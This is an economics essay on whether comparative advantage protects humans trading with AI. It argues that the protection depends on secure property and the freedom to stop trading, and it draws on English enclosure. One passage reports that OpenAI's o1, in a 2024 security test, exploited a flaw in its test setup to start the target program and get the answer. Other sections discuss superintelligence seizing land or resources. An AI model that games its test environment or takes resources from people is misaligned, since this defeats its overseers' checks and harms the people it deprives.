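# Secure property rights and the promise that trade with AI leaves humans better off

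## The promise that trade with AI leaves humans better off

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo formalised it in 1817, and it became a standard explanation of trade between countries. Economists and commentators now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that even if AI systems come to outperform people at every kind of work, people will still have something worth selling, and that a more capable trading partner should leave nobody poorer because each party can refuse a bad deal. This argument depends on two easily missed conditions: people must keep the land and other resources they started with, and they must be able to stop trading.

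### A farmer and an AI economy

In a simple example, a woman owns a plot of land. In a year she can grow 10 units of food, provide 5 units of services (such as repairs or lessons), or do any mix of the two. For each unit of services she provides, she gives up 2 units of food, which economists call her opportunity cost. Next to her land is an AI economy, made up of AI systems and the AI owners, who are the people and companies that own those systems and the computing power they run on. The AI economy can produce vastly more of both goods than she can, and it gives up only 0.2 units of food for each unit of services.

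She can gain from trade even though she is worse at both jobs, because the gains come from the difference between the two ratios. To grow one more unit of food, she gives up half a service, while the AI economy would give up five. She therefore has a comparative advantage in food, meaning that she gives up less of other goods to produce it.

Suppose she wants 6 units of food a year. Without trade, growing that much leaves her enough time and land to provide 2 services. If she can trade one unit of food for each service, she grows 10 units, keeps the same 6 and trades the other 4 for 4 services, twice as many as before. The AI economy gives up 0.8 units of food to make those services and receives 4 in return, so it gains 3.2.

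Any price between 0.2 and 2 food per service leaves both sides better off, but the split varies enormously across that range. At a price of 1.9, her 4 surplus units of food buy about 2.1 services, barely better than not trading with the AI economy at all, while at 0.25 they buy 16. Comparative advantage alone does not determine which price she gets, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) concedes in an otherwise optimistic argument. In its example, a master weaver in Lancashire is faster than the apprentice at every task but still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because the master gives up more by spending an hour away from the loom. Both benefit from this arrangement, but it does not determine how they divide the benefit.

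Economists use the word autarky for living on one's own resources and work, without trade. Under autarky, the farmer has 6 food and 2 services. The autarky guarantee is the result that a party that can refuse trade and is secure in what it owns ends up no worse off than under autarky, because it can turn down any offer that would leave it worse off. This minimum depends on the party's endowment, which is what it owns before trade begins: land, resources, tools and its own labour. A person with no land or tools may be able to produce almost nothing alone, in which case the guarantee still holds but ensures very little.

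### From trade to employment

People who argue about AI and work often conflate three claims: that some trade benefits both sides, that humans will keep jobs, and that those jobs will pay enough to live on. The farmer's arithmetic supports only the first. She sells what her own land grows and has no employer or wage.

In the widely discussed *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) responded to technologists who expect AI to put most people out of work. He argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than humans at every conceivable task. His reason is that AI runs on computing power, or compute, which is limited at any moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

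In Smith's toy example, one unit of compute can produce 1,000 dollars of value by working as a doctor for an hour, or 2,000 dollars as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces 200 dollars in an hour. If the AI sees the patient, society gets 1,000 dollars of value. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, society gets 2,200. So the human should take the appointment despite being five times worse at it. The example shows much less about the doctor's pay, except that nobody would pay more than 200 dollars for an hour that produces 200 dollars of value. Smith argues separately that pay would be high because a society made extremely rich by AI would bid up the price of whatever humans still do, and would readily pay 2,000 dollars for a doctor's appointment.

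Smith reissued *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 because, he wrote, most readers had taken him to mean that humans would definitely keep good jobs. In the new preface, he clarifies that comparative advantage protects human work if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting humans in the same way. He names two possible limits, scarce compute and legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use, and favours some form of legal restriction.

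Smith had already given the reason for this caution in the original essay. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them because horses needed urban land for stables and human time for their care, and both had become worth more in other uses. Smith thinks humans and AI would compete for energy. If more energy meant more compute, AI owners could bid the price of energy beyond what people can pay for fuel or even food. A critic raised the same worry in the online discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok's optimistic version of the argument. If AI can do everything a human does using fewer physical inputs, the critic objected, it makes more sense to spend the human's inputs on more AI.

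Smith doubts that things will go that far. He points to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have barely moved over time, so he argues that something other than energy must be making compute expensive, and people do not consume chip factories. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a factory can double in price while the computation it makes possible gets cheaper, as it has. Econlib cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Econlib replies that chips are close to a physical limit, with room for only about a 140-fold gain in density before a transistor's gate is one atom wide. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a flat surface grows with the square of that ratio, so the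 same figures would allow a gain nearer 20,000-fold.

Smith rejected readers' objection that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter, arguing that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so AI's time always has some better use. *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, by the economist Luis Garicano (2025), presents a model in which this holds only if creating a task for AI costs less than the task is expected to return. In the model, each solved problem is worth 1, and AI working alone solves a share *z* of the problems it attempts. Somebody must first turn a messy real-world need into a clear task that AI can attempt and a customer can check, at a cost *C*. When *C* is below *z*, firms keep creating tasks until they have used up the available compute, which then rents for *z* − *C*. With *z* at 0.8 and *C* at 0.5, compute rents for 0.3,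 and people earn wages because their work saves compute. When *C* is as high as *z*, task creation stalls, compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. AI that needs no human help then takes over the existing tasks, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the tasks.

In Garicano's account, AI replaces human workers, as machines replaced horses, only if it can work without people, compute outgrows the supply of tasks, and new tasks cost too much to create. This is a good reason to expect continued employment, but living standards are outside its scope because the model leaves out food, land and energy. Any wage above zero counts as success in the model, even if it is too low to buy food.

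### Work that does not feed the worker

Charles Dillon writes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage identifies who should do which task to maximise output, "not what anyone gets paid". If AI labour is cheap and its owners can easily create more of it, the wage at which employers will hire a human could approach zero, even while the human keeps a comparative advantage in something. Dillon adds that this problem already exists. Around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, and 78% cannot afford a healthy diet. Hunger there has many causes, and the figures don't measure what AI would do, but they show that having more productive trading partners does not ensure an adequate income. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people could retain comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

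Dillon also returns to the comparison with horses, whose numbers have fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe. The comparison is imperfect because horses owned no pasture and could not turn down a deal, so the autarky guarantee never covered them.

Matthew Barnett worked out how a wage could sink below the cost of staying alive, in an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in all labour tasks. He uses a textbook formula for a country's output:

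$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $W$ is land (or any other essential input that investment cannot increase), and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is $aAL^{a-1}K^bW^c$. AGI that can do any job amounts to a huge increase in $L$. If AI owners build new factories and roads at the same pace, $K$ rises too, but $W$ does not change, so each worker has less land to work with.

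Suppose, purely for illustration, that $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land. Output rises about 500-fold and the wage falls by half. Doubling $A$ would restore the wage. Barnett therefore thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives, because AGI would also speed up invention. But he does not expect invention to keep pace for ever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology nears its limits, the supply of land and energy determines whether wages hold up.

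In an economy of humans, wages stop falling at subsistence, because below it workers die and labour becomes scarce again. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running the AGI, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett imagines AI owners converting land to computer hardware until food is too expensive for someone living on wages. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These guesses already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer a human. He considers comparative advantage compatible with wages below subsistence, since the principle shows that trade benefits workers, but not that they gain enough to live on.

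Smith and Barnett disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both accept comparative advantage, and that it would not protect people who compete with AI for inputs they need to survive. They disagree about what will limit AI. If the limit is chips, which people can live without, the doctor in Smith's example keeps her patients, but if it is land and energy, wages fall as Barnett argues.

In Barnett's formula, the thousandfold expansion that halves the wage also raises the rent on an acre about 500-fold. The farmer who owns her plot would be rich, while her neighbour with only his labour to sell would be in trouble. Barnett expects that people could live well on dividends, government welfare and charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, go further and predict that living standards will climb steeply for most people while wages collapse, partly because people also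 earn income from investments. They published this on the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and have a stake in the forecast. The forecast also makes people's living standards depend on property instead of wages. Barnett allows in his Epoch essay that humans might eventually lose their wealth through violent revolution or expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent and without full payment, and that AGI could then be bad for them.

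Under the autarky guarantee, "better off" means better off than living alone on one's own resources. Hardly anyone lives that way now. Most people live by selling their work to other people, and someone who loses those customers to AI could become much poorer than today and still be better off in this sense. Humans as a group could go on trading among themselves as before, but only using the land and energy they still owned.

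The promise also depends on who owns the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another LessWrong essay, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that Ricardo's law never implied that Europeans arriving on a new continent would grow richest by trading peacefully with Native Americans and "leaving them their land". The inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land. In the farmer's case, trade brought the AI economy 3.2 units of food a year, but her plot grows 10, so the AI economy could gain more by taking the plot than by trading with her.

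## What the promise requires: ownership and the freedom to stop trading

The autarky guarantee has a short proof that works at any market price. One step requires that the farmer own her plot, and another requires that she be free to stop trading.

### The proof

Suppose again that one service costs 1 unit of food. Living alone, the farmer had 6 food and 2 services, which are worth 8 food at that price. She can still afford them, because she can produce them again, and selling them would bring in exactly what buying them would cost. She can do better by producing whatever is worth most on the market, which at this price means growing only food. That gives her 10 food, enough to buy her old 6 food and 2 services with 2 food to spare. Since she can still choose what she had before, if she picks something else, as she did when she took 6 food and 4 services, she must like it at least as much.

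The same reasoning works at other prices. At 0.25 food per service, her old bundle costs 6.5 food and she has 3.5 to spare. At 3, she would switch to providing services and earn 15, while the old bundle would cost 12, leaving her 3 to spare. She has nothing left over only if the price is 2, her own opportunity cost, and then she is as well off as she was before trading.

In symbols, let $p$ be the market prices, $c^a$ and $y^a$ what she consumes and produces alone, and $c$ and $y$ what she consumes and produces once she can trade. Then

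$$p\,c^a = p\,y^a \le p\,y = p\,c$$

The first equality holds because a person living alone consumes what she produces. The inequality holds because she produces whatever is worth most when a market is open. The last equality holds because she spends what she earns. So $c^a$ costs no more than $c$, which means she could have bought $c^a$ but chose something else.

The economist Paul Samuelson made the argument for countries in *The Gains from International Trade* (1939). He wanted to show that some trade is better than none without relying on the labour theory of value, an older theory of prices that critics had attacked as a special case. He returned to the subject in 1962. The class notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013) credit him with the theorem and prove it for a country with a single household. The household can gain by changing what it produces and what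 it consumes. Both gains can be zero, so the theorem guarantees only that trade leaves the household no worse off.

### Where ownership and exit come in

What the farmer can grow or buy depends on what she owns. Suppose someone takes half her plot but leaves her free to trade. She can now grow at most 5 units of food, less than the 6 she used to eat, and no price the AI economy would offer can restore what she had. The proof still holds, because trade cannot leave her worse off than living alone on the remaining half. But it only guarantees what she could get alone from the land she still owns, so every loss of land lowers that minimum.

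For the promise to hold, the farmer must be free to stop trading. Martín Alfaro, in notes on the gains from trade, treats autarky, with zero exports and zero imports, as one of the outcomes available to a trading economy. If the law obliged the farmer to deliver 4 food a year in return for a single service, she would still own all her land but end up with 6 food and 1 service, one service fewer than she had alone. A tax she could pay only by selling to the AI economy could have the same effect.

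The proof also assumes that she can buy and sell as much or as little as she likes at market prices. A single AI firm that controlled the market could instead make her an all-or-nothing offer, and then her minimum would depend entirely on whether she could refuse it.

A legal right to refuse trade does little for someone who can no longer manage alone. Suppose the farmer buys all her services for ten years. She sells her tools and forgets how to mend a pump, so a full year of work on services would now produce 1 instead of 5. Without trade, she would have 6 food and 0.4 services. A single seller could charge her 9 food per service and she would accept, because her 4 surplus food would still buy 0.44 services. She would then have less than a quarter of the services she began with, even though nobody had touched her land. At every date she does at least as well as her fallback at that date,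 but ten years of trade have reduced that fallback.

Competing sellers would keep the price low, so losing her skills would hurt her only if they all stopped selling. She could also keep in practice, though that takes time she could spend growing food to sell.

For most people the fallback is other people, such as mechanics, seed merchants and customers, and it can disappear when those people close their businesses. There is little evidence on how well such a fallback recovers. *What's so Great about Free Trade?* (2016), a post on an economics blog, describes the hollowing out of the industrial northeast and midwest of the United States and counts the social networks of those communities among the irreparable losses. The post doesn't measure this loss, and it is about workers and businesses that lost out under free trade, not people trying to leave a market. Still, it gives a reason to doubt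 that a local economy returns whenever people need it again.

### Owning the plot and renting it

The effect on land is easiest to see without the services. The plot yields its farmer 10 units of food a year. An AI firm would pay up to 100 units a year to put a data centre there.

If the farmer owns the plot securely, she will rent it out for anything above 10. This is her reservation price, the lowest price at which she would willingly part with the plot, ignoring what she could earn in her free time. At a rent of 40, she has four times her old income and the firm gains 60. Several firms bidding against each other would push the rent towards 100, while a single firm might pay little more than 10. She could still lose if she gives up her ability to farm the plot for too little. For instance, the firm might cover the soil in concrete and then offer her 5 when the lease runs out. A careful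 owner would charge for the concrete at the start.

Now suppose a tenant farms the plot, paying the landlord 4 food a year and keeping 6. The firm offers the landlord 40. The tenant cannot match an offer of four times the harvest, so the landlord lets the plot to the firm and the tenant takes the only job available, at a wage of 1. Together they used to have 10 food a year and now have 41. Humans as a group are about four times as rich, but the tenant has lost five-sixths of his income.

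Nobody took anything the tenant owned or forced him into a deal. He owned only his labour, which might produce nothing without land, so a wage of 1 is no worse for him than autarky. He lost a bargain with his landlord, and the guarantee does not cover bargains with other people.

In the standard trade model that MIT OpenCourseWare describes, countries can trade goods but not land or labour, so English buyers can bid for Portuguese wine but not for the vineyards. A theorist can relax this restriction by treating anything tradable as a good, and the promise that trade leaves people better off still holds for owners. But AI firms can bid for land and energy directly, and renters have to bid against them.

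### Gains to a group and gains to each person

People can lose even when only goods change hands. Vanderbilt University's *Gains from trade* (2018), a set of teaching slides, describes two people, Andy and Bob, who each start with 5 units of coffee and 25 of tea. Trading only with Andy, Bob buys 2.5 coffee at 5 tea each and reaches a satisfaction score of 68.75. When trade with outsiders begins, the price of coffee rises to 6 tea. Andy, who sells coffee, goes from 56.25 to 59, while Bob falls to 67. By the same formula, Bob would score about 66.7 if he had never traded with anyone. The autarky guarantee therefore holds for him, but only by a third of a point, and only in comparison with complete isolation, when he had already been trading with Andy.

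The slides also quote Samuelson's admission that trade cannot "be expected always to better each and every individual". People whose property is secure can still lose from trade. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a household that holds a special metal, which sells for a high price until the country starts trading with another where the metal is abundant. The household keeps its metal, but its income falls because ownership does not protect the metal's price.

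Which group loses from trade depends on what the trading partner has in abundance. Under a theorem that Samuelson published with Wolfgang Stolper in 1941, trade lowers the real earnings of whatever input is scarce at home. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, apply it to American manufacturing workers around 1990, who lost when the United States lowered its barriers to goods from countries with plentiful labour. An AI economy would have an enormous supply of labour, so the theorem, like Barnett's formula, implies that wages would fall and landowners would gain. Economists have since replaced the theorem's simple model with more realistic ones, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

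The landlord has gained 36 and the tenant has lost 5, so the landlord could compensate the tenant in full and keep 31. MIT OpenCourseWare proves that, in its model, such payments can always make free trade at least as good for every household as national autarky, where people trade only with others in their country. The government would have to know what each household used to consume, which is a lot to ask, according to the notes. Another method in the notes needs less information and uses taxes and subsidies to keep the prices people face at their earlier levels. In the tenant's case, the government would tax away 36 of the landlord's 40 in rent, add 5 to the tenant's wage and have 31 left to spend. It would still have to know a good deal about what each person owns.

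The theorem does not require the winners from trade to compensate the losers. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Glick and Lozada trace this test to a 1939 article by the economist Nicholas Kaldor. They object that if taking a car from a dealer and paying for it is good, it does not follow that taking the car without paying is good. Their paper is a polemic, and it goes so far as to conclude that economists should stay agnostic about free trade, but the objection to the test is sound on its own. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Distribution Matters* adds that compensation usually does not happen in practice. Kaldor's own example of people who might go uncompensated was landlords, who stood to lose from free trade, but when an AI firm bids for land, the landlord gains and the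 tenant needs the compensation.

### When taking costs less than paying

Now suppose the farmer owns the plot but the firm can seize it. Keeping it from her would cost the firm 3 food a year in guards, lawyers and the risk of punishment, leaving it with 97. The lowest rent she would accept is 10, which would leave the firm with 90. The firm therefore prefers seizure to any lease she would accept, even though a lease would have been profitable for both.

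The general condition is simple. Let $V$ be what the plot is worth to the firm, $R$ the rent and $T$ the yearly cost of taking it. A lease gives the firm $V - R$ and seizure gives it $V - T$, so taking beats trading whenever

$$T < R$$

The firm gets the use of the plot with or without a lease, so the plot's value does not affect whether it chooses to lease. A lease would produce a gain of 90 food a year for the two sides to share, but that gain does not protect the farmer.

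The cost of seizure also limits the rent she can charge. If seizure cost 30 a year, she could safely charge between 10 and 30 and be no worse off than under autarky, but if she asked for 40, the firm would find it cheaper to seize the plot. If seizure cost less than 10, no rent would be both high enough for her and low enough for the firm. Competition between firms might push her rent up to 90 and make her rich, but her plot would then be worth stealing for anyone who could do it for less than 90.

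So the farmer's ownership is secure, in the sense the proof needs, only while a buyer would lose more by taking the plot than by paying for it. Courts and police increase what a thief stands to lose, and so does the prospect of future business, since other owners may refuse to deal with a known thief. The law can also work against her. If a government ordered her to sell for the equivalent of 5 a year, half her reservation price, she would be worse off than under autarky even though the sale was legal.

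### Land worth more than the labour on it

Yudkowsky's remark about Native Americans and their land comes from his 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. It answers people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at almost every task) to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this share to $77 of the $170 billion owned by the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who does not give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

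Humans might not be able to pay for the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but argues that it assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist, when keeping a worker alive is not always profitable. He adds, in his remark about Native Americans, that the land may be worth more than the labour. On the imaginary plot, a person's labour earns 1 food a year and the land is worth up to 100 to the firm, so a firm that could have only one would choose the land.

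If a superintelligence could get more out of land or sunlight than humans can, that alone would be good for a secure owner. The farmer can charge a rent of 40 only because the firm values her plot at far more than the 10 she can grow on it. The owner is in danger when the superintelligence can also take the land for less than it would pay in rent.

Much of the essay is about how much a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky argues that companies train AI systems to persist at hard problems, and cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test setup, started the program itself and had it print the answer. Such persistence might explain why an AI system would want every plot. But it does not establish that taking a plot would be cheap, and even a firm that wanted every plot would rather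 pay 10 in rent than spend 30 on a seizure. The essay largely assumes that a superintelligence would have the power to take what it wanted.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts Yudkowsky's statements but objects to what they suggest about Ricardo. It argues that the fate of the horses does not refute Ricardo's theorem, because the theorem applies only to trading partners who own themselves and can choose to be left alone. The essay also corrects the point about land, arguing that Ricardo's model does imply Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully and leaving the land to its inhabitants. They may have been able to grow richer still by taking it, just as the AI firm makes 90 from a lease and 97 from seizure.

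To show that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee that both sides benefit, the essay describes an evil twin of Ricardo. In the twin's model, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. He should still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, as free trade would, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends entirely on what he wants. Their outside option, meaning what they can fall back on if they refuse a deal, is death rather than the self-sufficiency they have in Ricardo's own model.

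The two essays make nearly the same predictions. A later note by the horses essay's author says that the conditions for mutual benefit would probably fail with a superintelligence, which could force people to work or take their resources. An optimist can agree with both essays about Ricardo and still expect humans to do well, if laws, rival AI systems or the value of future dealings would keep the cost of taking, $T$, high. The case for that would have to be about power and institutions, because comparative advantage doesn't determine how large $T$ is.

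### Robbery that stops trade

Theft can also destroy trade when no one's land is taken. In *Anarchy and Autarky*, Anderson and Marcouiller (2005) add piracy to Ricardo's model of trade between two countries. People divide their labour between producing goods and piracy according to which earns them more, so the model determines how dangerous trade is instead of treating the danger as fixed. They find that without institutions for sharing risk and coordinating defence, trade disappears over most of the range of conditions the model allows, leaving each country in autarky.

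In the first example, a little robbery can be enough to leave the farmer no better off trading than staying at home. At a price of 1, robbers would have to take half of the food she sends to market. At a price of 1.9, they would have to take only 5%, because she gains very little from trade at that price.

Anderson and Marcouiller also find cases in which predation creates trade. In these cases, trade and piracy exist side by side, and better security makes some traders poorer because it changes the prices at which they exchange their goods.

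Piracy in this model makes trading costly, but people who give up trading lose only the gains from trade and keep the autarky minimum, which is what they can produce at home. A farmer who loses her shipments to robbers can go back to 6 food and 2 services a year, but if the AI firm has seized her plot, she has only her labour left.

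## English enclosure and the loss of the commons

Enclosure turned shared English farmland into separate private holdings. It went on for centuries, but from about 1750 landowners usually enclosed a village by obtaining an Act of Parliament. The Act abolished common rights, the legal or customary rights to graze animals, gather fuel or glean (pick up grain left after the harvest) on someone else's land. Legal owners of these rights received land in exchange, but people who had used the commons only by custom generally received nothing. The autarky guarantee would not have helped them, because it covers only what a party owns.

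Before enclosure, a village's crops typically grew in a few large fields, where each farmer owned or rented narrow strips scattered among everyone else's. Farmers cultivated their own strips, but after the harvest anyone with common rights could graze animals on the stubble (Shaw-Taylor 2025, *Who had access to common land?*). The common itself was an area of permanent grass, heath, fen or moor beyond the fields. Common rights came with land in the fields or with particular cottages, and the manor court limited how many animals each holder could graze. This limit, called a stint, was most often two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep for a cottage.

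### How an Act of enclosure worked

Landowners could enclose a whole parish (usually a village and its land) by private agreement only if all of them consented. Parliament could overrule those who refused. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how supporters of an enclosure applied to Parliament. They hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament a list of the parish's landowners that gave the value of each holding and whether its owner was in favour, against or indifferent.

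Parliament measured consent to an enclosure bill by the value of the land people owned, so labourers without land were not counted. By custom, the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value had to agree, though some bills passed with less. No general Act set a threshold until 1836, when one specified two-thirds. Parishes in the economists' land records had 41 landowners on average, so one person who owned most of the land could carry a bill against the other 40.

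A committee of MPs, usually from the same part of the country, checked each bill against Parliament's rules and heard objections. About a fifth of bills failed. If a bill passed, it appointed commissioners, usually three, whom its promoters had named in the draft. The commissioners had the parish surveyed, listened to people's claims and issued an award, a document and map that divided up the land. At Kingston Deverill, this took from June 1782 to August 1785. Anyone who disagreed with the commissioners could appeal to the courts.

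The award gave compact plots, free of common rights, to those who had owned strips or common rights. It often gave land to tithe owners too, in place of their share of the harvest. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, the three families who had pushed for enclosure owned 63% of the parish afterwards. A labourer who grazed a cow by custom had no property right to claim, so he did not appear in the award. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, takes this point from the historian J. D. Chambers. Tenants of cottages that carried common rights did little better, because the compensation went to the cottages' owners.

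Landowners also had to pay for the lawyer, the survey, the commissioners, new roads and fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate of at least £12 an acre. For a farmer with 20 acres, that came to £240, almost five times the farm's annual income, due when the enclosure took place. Some small owners could not borrow the money and had to sell. These were forced sales, meaning sales the owner would have refused if not for debt, tax, legal costs or the threat of a taking. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the same economists cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, which found that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes that enclosed and did not change in the others.

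The UK Parliament counts over 5,200 enclosure bills that became law between 1604 and 1914. They covered some 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England.

Karl Marx called these Acts a form of robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson called them "a plain enough case of class robbery", carried out under rules that property owners had written. According to Heldring and colleagues, most scholars now think there was little corruption and that commissioners followed the law scrupulously. But the rules they had to apply recognised grazing rights that came with a cottage and usually ignored those based only on habit.

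### What a cow was worth

Humphries argued, against the mainstream view, that common rights still mattered to working people in the eighteenth century. She valued these rights at market prices, or at the prices of similar goods where the rights themselves were not traded. The most valuable was pasture for a cow, which she estimated could bring in about half a male labourer's annual wage. Women in four south-eastern counties earned an average of only £5 to £8 in the early 1800s, so a woman who looked after a cow could contribute as much as one who went out to work. Commons also supplied turf, peat or gorse for fuel that families would otherwise have had to buy. One of Humphries's sources suggests that a hard-working family could glean enough grain for its bread through the winter. Women and children did most of this work, and when it ended, families depended more on wages and on whoever earned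 them.

The estimate that a cow was worth half a labourer's income is probably too high. Tan (2002), in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, points out that a cow gives no milk unless she has calved, and that contemporary writers assumed she did so every year at no expense. Tan assumes that two cows in three calved. On that assumption, the average cow on a common was worth £2.48 a year after the cost of feed and pasture. That was 14% of a labourer's income, which is still close to seven weeks' wages. Tan's estimate may be too low, because two specialised dairy farms in the same evidence had calving rates of 80% and 90%. A rate of 85% would raise the value to a little over £4, nearly a quarter of a labourer's income.

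Tan's main argument is that enclosure ended cottagers' access to a shared bull. Few cottagers could afford their own, so villages obliged a landowner to provide one for everyone, and Robert Ekins was fined 13 shillings and 4 pence in 1740 for failing to do so. After enclosure, a cottager had to hire a bull, which spent less time with the cow. Tan estimates that the chance of a calf fell from two-thirds to a half, which lowered the cow's value to £1.17. This would explain why cottagers at Baldon in Oxfordshire gave up their cows. They still had two to four acres each, but they had lost the shared bull they relied on to make use of the land.

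Some people who received compensation also lost out. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, an acre of enclosed land brought in about £0.39 more rent a year than an acre of open land. At that rate, a commoner needed 6.4 acres to make up for each cow he gave up, or 3.4 acres for each cow he kept with a hired bull. Most small claimants got two or three acres or, more commonly, less than one.

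### How many labourers had a cow to lose

This matters less if few labourers had common rights before enclosure. To find out, Shaw-Taylor identified who owned and rented the land and cottages that carried rights, and looked up their occupations. Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 such cottages in 1798. Labourers made up 64% of the men in the village but only 13–18% of the cottages' tenants. Farmers rented 69% of the cottages, and some held as many as five. From this and similar cases, Shaw-Taylor concludes that 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century, so most of the poor had nothing to lose at enclosure. An earlier article, *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002), reports the same pattern in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands.

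Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, reach a similar conclusion from the records of charity-owned land, which they treat as a sample of the whole country. They estimate that common land made up 27% of England in 1600, and that most of it was stinted, so people without formal rights could not use it. Waste open to the landless poor covered only 4% of England and was mostly low-quality land.

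The two sides are partly measuring different things. Shaw-Taylor counts people with a legal claim to graze animals, which would leave out a labourer whose neighbours tolerated his cow. Humphries believes that such customary use was widespread, and cites a survey of Yorkshire townships in which every established household could use the waste. But villages branded animals and fined people between 3 and 15 shillings for grazing too many, so large numbers of unauthorised cows would have been hard to hide. Shaw-Taylor's count is the best evidence for the Midlands around 1800. It means that only a minority of labourers lost a cow, though for them the loss was severe. The count is weaker evidence for the north of England, and it does not cover gleaning, which did not require a grazing right.

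Labourers owned only 2–3% of the cottages at Weston Turville, about one of the 53, so most labourers with access to the common were renting that access. If the common had been enclosed under the usual rules, their landlords would have received the land given as compensation. The labourers were in the same position as the tenant who farmed the imaginary plot until an AI firm outbid him.

### More wheat and fewer owners

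Supporters of enclosure argued that it would make farming more productive, and there are good reasons to think it could. A farmer with his own fields could plant turnips or rotate his crops to restore the soil without his neighbours' agreement. The size of the effect is hard to measure because parishes chose whether to petition Parliament for an enclosure Act. Many that never did had already enclosed much of their land privately and had little left to gain, so simply comparing them with parishes that petitioned would understate what the Acts achieved.

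Heldring and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some committees of MPs passed more bills than others. For each parish, they calculated the share of enclosure bills that succeeded among the 350 nearest other parishes. A high share suggests that local MPs were lenient, and so that the parish had a better chance of getting an Act. If lenient MPs affected farming only by making enclosure more likely, comparing parishes with lenient and strict MPs reveals the effect of enclosure. They made this comparison for about 3,600 parishes, using surveys of wheat yields from around 1836.

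Enclosure by Act raised wheat yields by an estimated 45%, though the plausible range runs from about 8% to 82%. It also made land ownership much more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient by 0.22 on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). The average parish was already at 0.74.

The 45% estimate applies only to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on how likely Parliament was to approve. The economists' estimate for all parishes together is 75–78% lower, or roughly 10%. There is also some reason to doubt the method. The result holds when they exclude the nearest 100 parishes from the calculation, but it shrinks to zero as they exclude more. That could be because distant parishes had different MPs, but the same pattern would appear if neighbouring parishes simply shared good conditions for growing wheat.

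A second comparison follows individual plots that belonged to charities, and finds that enclosure raised their rents by about 25%. Higher rents can reflect better harvests, or landlords taking a larger share of their tenants' income. In 1982, the economic historian Robert Allen compared 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had visited around 1770. Enclosed farms had higher rents but were no more productive, so Allen concluded that enclosure had mainly redistributed income from farmers to landlords. A decade later, he found that wheat yields were only 1.9% higher in enclosed parishes.

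Heldring and colleagues object that the only clue to how Young chose his farms is that he met the farmers at the York races, and that Allen's comparison does not account for parishes choosing whether to enclose. Both criticisms are fair, but *Commons Sense* (Clark 1998) gives another reason to expect a modest gain. Common fields lasted for at least 600 years, which would be strange if landowners could have profited greatly by abolishing them. Clark argues that enclosure was generally unprofitable before 1750 and became slightly more efficient only when prices changed.

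The estimates for wheat range from almost no increase to nearly 50%, and an increase of around 10% for the average parish seems more plausible than either extreme. There is much less disagreement that large landowners did well.

### How output can rise while wages fall

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that turning a shared resource into private property can raise total output and still make workers poorer. The shared resource in his model is open access, meaning that anyone may use it. Cohen and Weitzman (1975) then used the idea to interpret Marx's account of English enclosure in modern economic terms.

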